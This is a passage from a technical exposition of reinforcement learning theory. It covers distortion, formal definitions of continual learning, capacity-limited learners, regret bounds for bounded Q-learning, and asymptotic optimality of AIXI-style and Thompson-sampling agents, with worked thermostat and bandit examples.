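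An agent can have zero distortion while its performance is still improving. The bounded Q-learner in the thermostat's room stores its latest reading along with its table, so it meets the condition in Proposition 4.4. Its distortion is zero from the first observation, before it has learned anything useful. It may then improve a great deal by moving into new agent states, but the definition compares performance only between visits to the same state. With about $10^{58}$ states available, the learner might not return to one for a very long time. Abel and colleagues describe limiting distortion as a measure of *non-stationarity* relevant to performance, meaning changes in the agent's prospects that its own state doesn't capture. That description fits the definition better than the idea of a flat learning curve does.

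Other researchers use the word "distortion" for measures that are closer to quality. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) studies agents that compress their history into a fixed number of memory states. If $\mu(h,a)$ is the value of action $a$ after history $h$, and the agent takes action $\pi(m)$ in memory state $m$, its *decision distortion* is

$$\max_a \mu(h,a) - \mu(h,\pi(m)).$$

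Decision distortion is the value the agent loses by not taking the best action for its full history. For the player on the worse arm, it is 0.4, while Abel and colleagues' distortion is 0. The opposite holds for the always-moving agent with one state under the next-reward score. Its decision distortion is 0 because both actions earn the same next reward from any position, but its performance differs by 2 between visits.

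Dong and colleagues use an earlier measure, which Abel and colleagues adapted. It covers only the part of the agent state that describes the agent's current situation. For each such state and action, it is the largest gap between the action's *optimal* values after different histories that lead to that state, assuming the best possible behaviour from the next step on. If a single state covers both positions in the left-right example and $\gamma = 0.9$, "stay" is worth 10 on the right and 6.2 on the left, so the measure is 3.8, compared with a distortion of 1.05 for the agent that always moves. Because the measure uses optimal values rather than the agent's own performance, it can be used to bound how much reward a learner loses by merging histories.

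## Agents that never stop learning

The two definitions of convergence measure how far an agent has settled. But an agent whose surroundings keep changing may do better if it never settles. *Continual reinforcement learning* is the study of such problems. To define it, Abel and colleagues describe an agent as switching among a chosen set of fixed behaviours, then ask whether the switching ever stops.

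### Switching among fixed behaviours

An *agent basis* $\Lambda_B$ is any non-empty set of agents. A *learning rule* picks one of them for each history:

$$\sigma : \mathcal{H} \to \Lambda_B.$$

After history $h$, the chosen base agent $\sigma(h)$ supplies the probabilities of the next action, $\sigma(h)(h)$. A basis *generates* an agent $\lambda$ in an environment $e$ if some learning rule reproduces the agent after every realizable history:

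$$\exists \sigma\ \ \forall h \in \mathcal{H}^{\lambda,e}\ \ \lambda(h) = \sigma(h)(h).$$

A basis generates a set of agents if it generates every member. For a neural network, the basis might contain one agent for each setting of the weights, with gradient descent as the learning rule. For a heater, it might contain just "always on" and "always off". The working thermostat then follows the learning rule that picks "always on" after a cold reading and "always off" after a warm one.

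An agent *sometimes reaches* a basis if, after at least one realizable history, it behaves like a single base agent forever:

$$\exists h \in \mathcal{H}^{\lambda,e}\ \ \exists \lambda_B \in \Lambda_B\ \ \forall h' \in \mathcal{H}^{\lambda,e}_h\ \ \lambda(hh') = \lambda_B(hh').$$

Otherwise it *never reaches* the basis. An agent is a *continual learning agent* relative to a basis if the basis generates the agent and the agent never reaches the basis.

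The working thermostat is a continual learning agent relative to the behaviours "always on" and "always off". In its usual room, both readings stay possible after every history, so it never settles into either behaviour. Yet it has followed one fixed rule from the start and learns nothing in the ordinary sense.

Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. We can build one by numbering the realizable histories. One base agent copies the original on the even-numbered histories and does something different on the odd-numbered ones, and a second does the reverse. The learning rule picks whichever base agent copies the original on the current history. Three base agents could each copy the original on every third history, four on every fourth, and so on. They therefore say that we can describe every agent as searching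 through a basis, and they take this search to be "the behavioral signature of learning".

A small change to the proof gives the stronger result that every agent, even a rock, is a continual learning agent relative to some basis. The two base agents now take turns according to the length of the history instead of its number. Every history then has continuations on which each base agent differs from the original, so the original never reaches the basis. For example, the thermostat jammed on "on" is a continual learning agent relative to the two alternating behaviours from the discussion of reference frames, "on, off, on, off" and "off, on, off, on". However, every agent immediately reaches any basis that contains it.

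### Problems whose best agents never settle

A continual reinforcement learning problem consists of an environment $e$, a performance measure $v$, a set $\Lambda$ of available agents, and a smaller basis $\Lambda_B \subset \Lambda$ that generates them all. It must also be true that

$$\text{every } \lambda^* \in \Lambda^* \text{ never reaches } \Lambda_B, \qquad \Lambda^* = \arg\max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} v(\lambda, e).$$

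In words, all the best agents keep switching forever. No base agent can then be among the best.

Abel and colleagues give the example of a program that labels a stream of objects whose statistics drift over time. The basis contains every fixed classifier. This is a continual learning problem if the drift is large enough that only agents that keep changing classifiers are optimal, but not if one classifier is best for the whole stream.

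As written, the definition also includes problems that have no best agent. Suppose an agent that waits $n$ steps before pressing a button earns a reward of $1 - 1/(n+1)$ on every later step. Waiting one step longer always raises the average reward, so no agent is best. The condition that no best agent ever settles then holds only because there are no best agents, even if every available agent settles on waiting or on pressing. Requiring at least one best agent would fix this.

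### The switching experiment

Abel and colleagues' main example is a gridworld made of ten MDPs with the same states and actions but different walls and rewards. At each step, the environment switches to another MDP with probability 0.001, so each one lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent sees its current position but not which MDP is active. The basis contains every policy that takes the highest-valued action in some table of values 85% of the time and a random action the other 15%.

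Abel and colleagues compared two Q-learning agents that both explored at this rate. One kept a step size of 0.1, and the other reduced its step size to zero over time. Over 250 runs, the agent with the fixed step size earned the higher average reward. They call the conclusion "unsurprising", and the experiment illustrates the definition more than it tests it.

They argue that no fixed policy can be optimal here because the best policy for one MDP is not the best for the next. The argument also requires the changes to be slow enough for an agent to exploit. If a fresh coin toss at every step determines which of two buttons gives a reward, the best button keeps changing, but no agent can do better than one that always presses the left button. With about 1,000 steps between switches, an agent has time to find out what has changed.

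In simpler problems we can calculate how fast an agent should keep learning. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider a hidden quantity that drifts according to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \eta\,\theta_t + \text{noise},$$

where the noise keeps the variance of $\theta$ at 1. The agent sees a noisy reading $Y_{t+1}$ of $\theta_t$ and updates its estimate by $U_{t+1} = U_t + \alpha(Y_{t+1} - U_t)$. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true value, the best step size is about 0.47 for $\eta = 0.95$ and 0.25 for $\eta = 0.99$. Slower drift favours averaging over more readings, but the best step size stays above zero as long as the quantity keeps drifting. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in their model of limited memory, the best step size is the same however much information the agent can retain.

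### How strict "never" is

The agent that reduces its step size is meant to be the one that stops learning, but whether it stops under the formal definition depends on how its step size approaches zero.

If the step size becomes exactly zero, the table stops changing and the agent has reached the basis. A step size that only shrinks towards zero, as Watkins and Dayan's theorem requires, can keep the agent from ever reaching it. A simple example is a bandit player that tracks each arm's average reward and usually plays the arm with the higher average. With arms that pay 40% and 80% of the time, it ends up favouring the better arm forever with probability one. After any history, though, a long enough run of bad luck would reverse its preference. Such a run is always realizable, so the player never reaches the basis. It is therefore a continual learning agent, even though it is a standard example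 of a convergent learner.

Conversely, suppose a player switches arms after every failure, unless its first twenty plays all pay, in which case it stays on that arm forever. If it starts on the arm that pays 40% of the time, the chance of twenty payments in a row is about 1 in 91 million. The player almost certainly never settles, but it isn't a continual learning agent because it would settle after one realizable history.

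Minimal size has the same weakness. Abel and colleagues mention variants that require an agent to settle with probability one, or only to come close to a base agent. The probability-one version would classify both players as expected.

No general procedure can decide whether an agent reaches a basis. Abel and colleagues prove this using the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this for every program. Suppose the environment runs a program one step at a time and shows the agent its progress. The agent reports "not yet" until the program finishes and "halted" from then on. It reaches the basis whose only member always reports "halted" exactly when the program finishes, so a procedure that could decide whether an agent reaches a basis would also solve the halting problem. A similar argument shows that no general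 procedure can decide whether a basis generates a set of agents.

The agent in this proof needs only two states, so the difficulty comes from the environment. If the agent, the environment and each base agent in a finite list have finitely many states, we can settle the question by checking every combination of states that can occur.

### Changing the basis

The most serious objection to the definition is that the basis does too much of the work. Abel and colleagues state the problem themselves in their Theorem 4.1. Take a continual learning problem in which some available agent is neither in the basis nor among the best. Adding the best agents to the basis makes the problem an ordinary one, although the environment, the rewards and the available agents are all the same as before. (The proof assumes that a best agent exists.)

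In the thermostat's room, for example, let the available agents be all deterministic heater controllers, scored by average reward. The working thermostat scores 0.7, the highest possible, while "always on" scores 0.5 and "always off" scores 0. An agent that commits to "always on" or "always off" after some history lowers its expected average, because that history has positive probability. This two-state MDP is therefore a continual learning problem relative to the basis of "always on" and "always off". It is not one if the basis contains all four fixed rules that choose an action from the last reading.

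In reply, Abel and colleagues conjecture that any definition of continual learning must rest on some arbitrary reference object. They also argue that the basis isn't arbitrary in practice, because designers choose a network architecture and a learning algorithm under limits on memory and computing power. The settings of the network's weights are then the obvious basis, and gradient descent is the obvious learning rule.

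The second reply works when a designer wants to know whether a particular set of weights will ever stop changing, but it works less well for systems that adapt in more than one way. A recurrent network carries memory from step to step, so it can keep adjusting its behaviour after its weights have stopped changing. It has then stopped learning relative to a basis of weight settings, but it may never stop relative to a basis that contains only behaviours that ignore this memory. An outside observer who can't see the design has even less information for choosing a basis, and frame-dependence raises the same difficulty for agency in general.

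In an appendix, Abel and colleagues suggest preferring the smallest basis that generates the agents of interest. For deterministic heater controllers, no basis is smaller than the pair "always on" and "always off". But the two alternating behaviours also generate every such controller, since at every step one of them is "on" and the other is "off". The jammed thermostat has settled relative to the constant pair but never settles relative to the alternating pair, while the working thermostat never settles relative to either. Because the two pairs are the same size, preferring the smallest basis doesn't determine which one to use.

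### Settled size and unsettled behaviour

Limiting size doesn't require a basis, so it doesn't always indicate whether an agent is learning under this definition. The table compares the two for agents from earlier sections.

| Agent | Minimal size | Basis | When it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 2 from the start | "Always on" and "always off" | Never |
| Working thermostat | 2 from the start | The four rules based on the last reading | At once |
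| Jammed thermostat | 1 from the start | The two alternating behaviours | Never |
| Five-state bandit player | 5, then 3, then 1 | "Always arm 1" and "always arm 2" | After two steps |
| Five-state bandit player | 5, then 3, then 1 | Any basis that contains the player | At once |

Measured by minimal size, both thermostats converged before their first action, although each has a basis on which it never settles. The player in the last row reaches the basis at once, but its minimal size still has to fall from 5 to 1. "Converged" therefore doesn't imply "stopped learning", nor the reverse.

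The two definitions are close when the basis is the set of all fixed distributions over actions. An agent never reaches this basis if and only if, after every realizable history, it still needs at least two states to produce the rest of its behaviour. The definitions can still disagree, as they do for the player that waits on arm 1 for its first reward. Its limiting size is 2, but it reaches the basis as soon as the reward arrives.

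### Environments that recur

Researchers who score agents by average reward usually assume that the environment is *ergodic*. Roughly, this means that the agent can't get permanently stuck in one part of the environment, so its long-run average reward doesn't depend on where it started. Continual learning might seem to require the opposite, an environment that never returns to its earlier conditions.

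Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, proved that continual learning and ergodicity are independent, in that a continual learning problem may have an ergodic or a non-ergodic environment. Their ergodic example has a single state and two actions. One action is better for $n$ steps, the other for the next $m$ steps, and the pattern repeats forever. In their non-ergodic example, the agent starts at random in one of two sealed rooms, and the best action in each room keeps changing.

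The result is correct, but whether the ergodic example is continual again depends on the basis. The position in the reward schedule is part of the environment's state, so the environment has $n+m$ states arranged in a loop. It is still ergodic, because the agent keeps passing through all of them. If the agent can see its position in the loop, and the basis contains every rule from positions to actions, one of the best agents is in the basis and the problem is no longer continual.

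The thermostat's room gives a simpler proof that ergodicity doesn't rule out continual learning. Both of the room's states can always recur and its rewards never change, yet it is a continual learning problem relative to "always on" and "always off". Rojas and Lee also mention an agent whose function for estimating values is too simple to represent a large, unchanging environment all at once. Because of this limit, the agent has to keep revising its estimates as it moves around.

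### Why limited memory favours endless learning

Kumar and colleagues build their account of continual learning on these limits. They ask which agent earns the highest average reward when computing power is restricted, and in their theoretical work they express the restriction as a limit on memory. With $U_t$ for the agent state, $\psi$ for its update rule and $\pi$ for the policy, the problem is

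$$\max_{\psi,\,\pi}\ \bar{r}_{\psi,\pi} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sup_t H(U_t) \le C,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward, $H$ is entropy and $C$ is the agent's *information capacity*.

A bounded agent with $n$ states has an entropy of at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so it satisfies this constraint for some $C$. The reverse isn't true, because a memory with infinitely many states can still have low entropy if most of them are rare. Kumar and colleagues also allow the update rule to be random. They acknowledge that limited computing power doesn't strictly imply limited memory, since an agent could store its whole history and look up only a few entries at each step, but they argue that limited computing power does limit memory in practical designs.

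Capacity limits how well an agent can predict. Kumar and colleagues prove that an agent's memory can reduce its expected prediction error by at most $H(U_t)$. Suppose the next label is one of eight equally likely classes, and the full history determines which. An agent with no memory has an error of 3 bits, and a capacity of 1 bit can reduce that to 2 bits at best, however long the agent runs.

One of their examples is a stream of bits in which each bit differs from the last with an unknown probability $p$. The agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. An agent with unlimited memory learns which value is correct, then predicts that the next bit will be the same if $p$ is 0.1 and different if $p$ is 0.7. It is eventually right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, an average of 80%.

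An agent with a capacity of 1 bit can't store both the last bit and what it has learned about $p$. According to Kumar and colleagues, its best strategy is to remember the last bit and rely on the average value of $p$, which is 0.4 here. It therefore always predicts "same". Depending on $p$, it is right 90% or 30% of the time, an average of 60%, and the shortfall of 20 percentage points never disappears.

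The agent can do better than that strategy by using its one bit to store its current prediction, keeping the prediction when it is right and changing it half the time when it is wrong. In the long run it is then right a fraction $1/(1+2p)$ of the time, which is 83% or 42% depending on $p$, an average of 62.5%. This agent also keeps changing its prediction forever and falls permanently short of 80%, so Kumar and colleagues' broader point still holds.

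It is less clear what the case shows about learning, because whether the agent ever settles depends on the basis. Kumar and colleagues describe their 1-bit agent as tracking a target that keeps changing, namely the latest bit, and it never settles if the basis is "always 0" and "always 1". But the agent, like the thermostat, follows a fixed rule, "predict the same bit again", so it has settled from the start if the basis contains rules based on the last bit.

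Their example of predicting electricity prices is closer to what people ordinarily mean by learning. Prices alternate between two fixed patterns, one for each season. A large network can learn both and then stop learning, but a small network that can hold only one has to relearn the current pattern each time the season changes. For example, if a season lasts 90 days, relearning takes 10 days, and the wrong pattern is useless, the small network predicts well on 89% of days. If it stopped learning after the first season, it would predict well on only half. Capacity-constrained learners can therefore benefit from continual learning even when the environment follows fixed laws. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (2025) makes the same point in a study of predicting a noisy signal with limited memory.

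Kumar and colleagues also tested the effect of capacity on networks that classify handwritten digits. Every other task, starting with the first, scrambled the pixels and labels in the same way, and each task in between used a new scrambling. One agent kept its network and stored examples, while another erased both after each task. Erasing hurt performance when tasks lasted 2,000 steps, but it made only a slight difference when they lasted 20,000, because the agent then had plenty of time to relearn.

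They then repeated the longer tasks with hidden layers of 100, 25 and 10 units instead of 1,000. As the networks shrank, the agent that erased everything began to do better. With 10 units, the other agent's accuracy fell over time. This fits the theory, but the result comes from only three runs, and gradient descent may also have trouble retraining a small network that has already adapted to other tasks. The erasing agent also benefited because its resets coincided with the task changes.

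### Adding conditions on resources

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) would rule out that advantage by adding practical conditions to Abel and colleagues' definition. The agent must learn during a single uninterrupted lifetime, with no outside signal marking where one task ends and the next begins, and no reset that undoes the effects of its actions. It must also work within stated limits on storage, model size and computation.

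The resource limits rule out some easy ways to avoid forgetting. An agent can retain old skills by replaying all its past experience or training a separate model for every task, but it then needs ever more storage or computing power. Meinert and colleagues also warn against tuning an agent's settings over complete lifetimes, because an agent with only one life could not see those results before choosing its settings. Kumar and colleagues partly guard against this by tuning on one sequence of tasks and testing on others.

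Meinert and colleagues include these conditions in a list of ten properties they consider desirable, such as long-term memory and planning at several levels. They don't present the list as a new formal definition of continual learning, or the properties as necessary or sufficient for it. They know of no published evaluation in which a single agent has shown all ten.

Requiring every base agent to fit within a stated memory limit could also narrow the choice of basis. If each base agent has only one state, it can only follow a fixed distribution over actions, which excludes the alternating behaviours and the thermostat's own rule. All the heater bases described above fit within two states, so a two-state limit doesn't help to choose between them.

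## How well a bounded agent can perform

An agent can settle on the wrong arm, or keep learning forever without earning much. To judge the outcome itself, researchers often calculate an agent's *regret*, the reward it gives up compared with a reference policy. If the policy $\pi$ earns $\lambda_\pi$ per step in the long run, the agent's regret after $T$ steps is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\pi(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\lambda_\pi - R_{t+1})\right].$$

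If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per step shrinks to zero.

Dong and colleagues prove a regret bound for an agent that learns from a summary of its history. The bound applies to every environment, because the proof doesn't assume that the agent can see the environment's state or that the environment ever returns to its starting conditions.

### Three parts of an agent state

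They divide the agent state into three parts:

- The *situational state* summarises the agent's current circumstances. The paper's 2021 preprint called it the *aleatoric state*.
- The *epistemic state* holds what the agent has learned about the environment.
- The *algorithmic state* holds everything else, such as a clock or random numbers.

The example is a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs $0.50, while slow service is free but has a 50% chance of finishing at each step. New customers arrive less often if any of the last dozen customers had a long wait. The situational state records only whether a customer is present. The epistemic state is a table of action values and how often the agent has tried each entry, and the algorithmic state is the time.

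Always serving fast earns $0.50 per step, and always serving slowly earns about $0.09. An agent that starts with slow service and occasionally tries fast service will conclude that fast service loses money, because a few instances of it don't repair the station's reputation. In 200 simulated runs, Dong and colleagues' agent eventually learned to do better.

### Optimism and a growing horizon

Their agent uses a version of Q-learning. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent plans about $\tau$ steps ahead by using the discount factor $\gamma = 1 - 1/\tau$. After taking action $a$ in situational state $s$ for the $N$th time and arriving in $s'$, it makes the update

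$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\left\{\tau,\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N}}\right]\right\}.$$

The agent always takes the action with the highest entry. Every entry starts at the cap $\tau$, the largest possible discounted reward, and the bonus $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ favours actions the agent has rarely tried. An action's entry therefore stays high until experience lowers it, so the agent explores without needing random actions.

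A fixed horizon would permanently limit how far ahead the agent plans, so the discount factor rises over time. At steps 20, 40, 80 and so on, the agent sets its horizon $\tau$ to the fifth root of the current time, raises every entry by the increase in $\tau$, and resets its counts. The next visit to an entry then replaces its old value completely. The horizon grows so slowly that the agent needs $10^{10}$ steps before it plans 100 steps ahead.

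### The regret bound

With $S$ situational states and $A$ actions, the preprint gives the bound

$$\mathrm{Regret}_\pi(T) \le \left(120\sqrt{SA\ln(2T^2)} + 5\tau_\pi\right)T^{4/5} + 3\bar\Delta T + (54SA + 18\ln T)\,T^{1/5} + 2\tau_\pi^5.$$

The *averaging time* $\tau_\pi$ measures how long it takes to assess the reference policy. It is the smallest number for which the policy's expected average reward over any $T$ steps, starting from any history, is within $\tau_\pi/T$ of its long-run average. $\bar\Delta$ is the largest value of the researchers' distortion measure, the spread in an action's optimal value across histories with the same situational state, over all planning horizons of at least $\tau_\pi$. (The paper later restates $\tau_\pi$ as the smallest gap between a short-run average and the long-run one, which would make it zero for the working thermostat.)

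The thermostat example has two readings and two actions, so $SA = 4$. The distortion is zero because the last reading is the room's state. The working thermostat's expected next reward is 0.8 after a warm reading and 0.3 after a cold one, and its expected reward on every later step is 0.7. Its expected total reward therefore differs by at most 0.4 from the total that the long-run rate would give. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its averaging time is 0.27.

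| Term | Source of the loss | Per step, $T = 10^6$ | Per step, $T = 10^{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120\sqrt{SA\ln(2T^2)}\,T^{4/5}$ | Learning the table | 80.6 | 0.097 |
| $5\tau_\pi T^{4/5}$ | Planning over too short a horizon | 0.084 | 0.00005 |
| $3\bar\Delta T$ | Merging different histories | 0 | 0 |
| $(54SA + 18\ln T)\,T^{1/5}$ | Starting again at each change of horizon | 0.007 | Almost 0 |
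| $2\tau_\pi^5$ | Early steps, when the horizon is shorter than $\tau_\pi$ | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

No agent can lose more than 1 per step here, so a bound of 80.6 is uninformative. The bound falls below 1 only after about $4 \times 10^{16}$ steps, or 1.3 billion years at one step per second.

The preprint's settings for the bonus make the agent itself slow to improve too. An entry at the cap stays there as long as $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ is at least $1 - r$. With the printed value of $\beta$, this holds from step 20 until after step ten million, whatever the rewards are. Rewards in that time don't affect the agent's actions, and it usually chooses at random among entries tied at the cap. Dong and colleagues found in simulation that the agent takes very long to improve with these settings, and they used smoother schedules with a smaller bonus for their main results. They present the bound as a source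 of qualitative insight.

### What the bound depends on

The number of environment states doesn't appear in the bound. Adding millions of other rooms to the thermostat's environment wouldn't change the bound if they had no effect on the thermostat's room. The number of steps the agent needs to compete with a policy depends on the size of the agent's table and grows with $\tau^5$, where $\tau$ is the policy's averaging time.

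A complicated environment can still weaken the guarantee by raising the distortion or the averaging time. In the earlier example of a lobby that leads to a good room or a bad one, the long-run average depends on which room the agent enters, so the averaging time is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Dong and colleagues explain that an infinite averaging time means an agent may not be able to undo its mistakes.

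In the long run, the agent loses at most $4\bar\Delta$ per step compared with the best policy of any kind, where $\bar\Delta$ is the distortion. Learning accounts for $3\bar\Delta$ of this bound, and the rest is there because even the best policy based on situational states may lose $\bar\Delta$. In some environments, certain older planning methods lose nearly $\tau\bar\Delta$ per step, where $\tau$ is the averaging time of that best policy. With $\bar\Delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 50$, the older methods could lose almost 0.5 per step, while the agent loses at most 0.04.

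Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee is informative only if $\bar\Delta$ is below 1/4. The service station's distortion is far higher. Suppose the station is empty and the last customer had a long wait. Even with fast service from then on, it takes about 120 steps to serve the dozen customers needed to restore the station's reputation. The station earns about $6 in that time, compared with $60 with a good reputation. The situational state is "no customer" in both cases, so the distortion is about 54, or 36 after rescaling. The bound is therefore uninformative in the paper's own example, although the agent does well there.

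The agent is not strictly bounded, because its clock runs forever and its table values grow with the horizon. Apart from rounding errors in the table, finite memory is enough for the guarantee to hold on any run of known length, but not on an endless run.

### Q-learning without the Markov property

Zero distortion is also the central condition in Majeed and Hutter (2018), *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*. They assume a map from histories to a finite set of states. If two histories share a state, every action must have the same optimal value after both, but the probabilities of what happens next may differ. They prove that the Q-learning table converges to the optimal values if rewards are bounded, every state-action pair keeps occurring, and the step sizes meet Watkins and Dayan's conditions.

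In an MDP, each update moves the table, on average, towards a target that depends only on the table. Here the target also depends on the history $h$:

$$(F_h q)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[r + \gamma \max_b q(s',b)\right].$$

For every history $h$, applying $F_h$ multiplies the largest error in the table by at most $\gamma$. The optimal values are the fixed point of every $F_h$, so the updates all move the table towards those values, whatever order the histories come in.

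*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) first tests an example with four hidden states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which the learner sees only the last digit. The next visible digit is always 1 from 10 but is 1 only half the time from 00, so the visible digit doesn't have the Markov property. However, 00 gives a reward of 0.24 and 10 gives none, which exactly offsets the difference. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 00 and 10 both have a value of 4.74, while 01 and 11 both have a value of 5.26. The learner's estimates started at 8 and 3 and, averaged over 40 runs, converged to the correct values. The paper also tests a case with two actions and infinitely many hidden states.

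Majeed and Hutter's condition is sufficient for convergence but necessary only for convergence to the optimal values, though they call it necessary for convergence in general. It is necessary for optimal values because a table with one entry per state can't hold two different values for the same action. The machine that rewards pressing a different button from last time violates the condition, yet a learner with one state still converges there, to 9 and 8.2. Kara and Yüksel prove convergence without the condition. Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, for agents that compress their history with a recurrent network. The quality of the limit then depends on how well the network represents the history.

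Mapping histories to states may require unlimited memory, even when there are only a few states. For example, a state that records whether there have been at least as many cold readings as warm ones has only two values, but no bounded agent can keep it up to date. Dong and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the agent to compute each situational state from the previous one.

### Agents with unlimited resources

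A separate line of research sets aside memory and computing limits altogether. Its central model is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers a countable class of environments, such as all those that a computer program could simulate, and gives each environment $\nu$ a positive prior weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and predicts with the mixture

$$\xi(o \mid h,a) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\nu(o \mid h,a),$$

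where $o$ includes the reward. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward in $\xi$. No computer could run it.

AIXI is optimal on average according to its own prior, but it may never learn to act well in the environment it is actually in. Suppose arm 1 always pays 0.5, and arm 2 pays either 1 every time or nothing every time. The agent gives the better possibility a weight of 1%. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, staying on arm 1 is worth 0.5, while trying arm 2 once is worth

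$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.456.$$

The agent therefore never tries arm 2, never changes its beliefs, and loses 0.5 per step forever if arm 2 is good. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) notes that Bayesian agents can fail this way even when the class is finite and every environment has positive weight.

*Asymptotic optimality* is a stricter test of learning. It requires that, in every environment $\mu$ in the class,

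$$V^*_\mu(h_t) - V^\pi_\mu(h_t) \to 0$$

along the histories the agent itself produces. Here $V^\pi_\mu$ is the agent's discounted performance and $V^*_\mu$ is the best possible performance from the same history. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proposes a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires the gap to shrink to zero with probability one, while the weak version requires this only of the gap's average over time, so the agent may keep exploring at a decreasing rate.

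*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that a simple Bayesian agent passes a version of the test in which the *expected* gap shrinks to zero. The agent samples one environment according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover nearly all the discounted reward, and then samples again. When $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 steps cover 99% of the discounted reward. In the example above, the agent would sample the good version of arm 2 about once in a hundred draws, so it would eventually discover whether arm 2 is good.

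Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\rho$ a sampled one, and $\pi_\mu$ and $\pi_\rho$ their best policies. Late in a run,

$$V_\mu^{\pi_\mu} \approx V_\rho^{\pi_\mu} \le V_\rho^{\pi_\rho} \approx V_\mu^{\pi_\rho}.$$

The inequality holds because $\pi_\rho$ is the best policy for $\rho$. The approximations hold because the agent keeps sampling every environment that retains weight, so it keeps testing both policies. If $\rho$ made wrong predictions about either policy, it would lose its weight.

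The agent doesn't pass the strong version. Leike and colleagues describe a class of environments in which a rewarding path might open after any step, and place the agent in the one where it never opens. Each failed attempt rules out only the steps already passed, so the agent tries the path infinitely often, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ the gap is at least 0.045 each time. Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomised agent could do better. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents one that does, provided its planning horizon is bounded. This agent explores more when it expects exploration to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in.

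Such agents can lose a lot of reward before they perform well. Leike and colleagues consider a bandit with 1,001 arms, in which arm 1 gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown arm gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a Bayes-optimal agent stays on arm 1 and loses 10 over 1,000 steps, relative to always choosing the best arm. They put the loss from Thompson sampling at about 500, assuming the agent draws a new sample after every step. Under their own rule, with the agent committing to each sample for 44 steps, the loss would be about 990.

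### A universal agent without a world model

AIXI and Thompson sampling both use an explicit model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the first proof of a similar guarantee for an agent without one. The agent, AIQI, uses a Bayesian mixture to predict its future reward after each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and otherwise picks one at random.

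AIQI can't check a prediction until the rewards it covers have arrived. It therefore rounds its total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps to one of $M$ levels, and inserts the result into its history only once every $N$ steps. It uses $N$ predictors, one for each position in that cycle.

Kim and Lee prove that with suitable settings, the gap from the best possible performance eventually stays at or below any chosen $\varepsilon$, with probability one. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, their conditions allow random choices on 0.1% of steps, 1,000 reward levels, a horizon of 66 steps and 104 predictors. The main assumption is that each mixture already contains the true distribution of the agent's future rewards. This is circular, because that distribution depends on the agent's policy, which depends on the mixture. They resolve the circularity with an idealised device called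 a *reflective oracle*. They also assume a perfect Bayesian learner, which rules out practical problems such as forgetting.

Neither AIQI's guarantee nor asymptotic optimality requires caution. Suppose one of two buttons permanently destroys the agent's chance of any reward. If AIQI acts at random on 0.1% of steps, it presses that button after 2,000 steps on average, or sooner if it also chooses it deliberately. After that, no action can earn any reward, so whatever the agent does is optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) makes the same point about strong asymptotic optimality.

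Regret does include the damage from a trap, because it compares the agent with a policy that never fell into it. Leike and colleagues have to assume that the environment is *recoverable* to show that Thompson sampling's regret grows more slowly than $T$. In a recoverable environment, the loss from past mistakes shrinks to zero once the agent switches to the best policy. They also need conditions on the discounting, and unlike Dong and colleagues, they don't give a rate.

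### What finite memory rules out

These guarantees don't apply to bounded agents. AIXI, Thompson sampling and AIQI all base their predictions on the entire history, and their hypothesis classes may be infinite. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can pass even the paper's weak test on every computable deterministic environment.

For any bounded agent with two buttons, we can construct an environment in which it performs poorly. The environment contains a copy of the agent's finite table of states, update rules and action probabilities, and uses the agent's actions to track its current state. At each step, it gives a reward of 1 for the button the agent is less likely to press and 0 for the other. The agent receives at most 0.5 per step on average, whereas a policy that always presses the rewarded button receives 1. The gap is at least 0.5 after every history. Adding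 states to the agent doesn't help, because a slightly larger environment can produce the same gap for the larger agent.

Restricting the class to two bandits isn't enough either. No bounded agent, whether or not it uses Q-learning, is certain to settle on the better arm in both, by the earlier argument about swapped arms.

A useful guarantee for a bounded agent therefore needs a less demanding benchmark than the best policy for every environment. Dong and colleagues compare their agent with policies that use the same situational states. Under bounded optimality, a program is compared with others that can run on the same machine.

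## Agents that are part of their environment

In the models so far, the agent's computation takes place outside the environment, so nothing that happens in the thermostat's room can rewrite its update rule or erase its agent state. But a real thermostat's circuits follow the same physical laws as the air around them, and a flood could destroy the thermostat. An *embedded agent* is computed by its environment, which can therefore change or destroy it.

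### A value without actions

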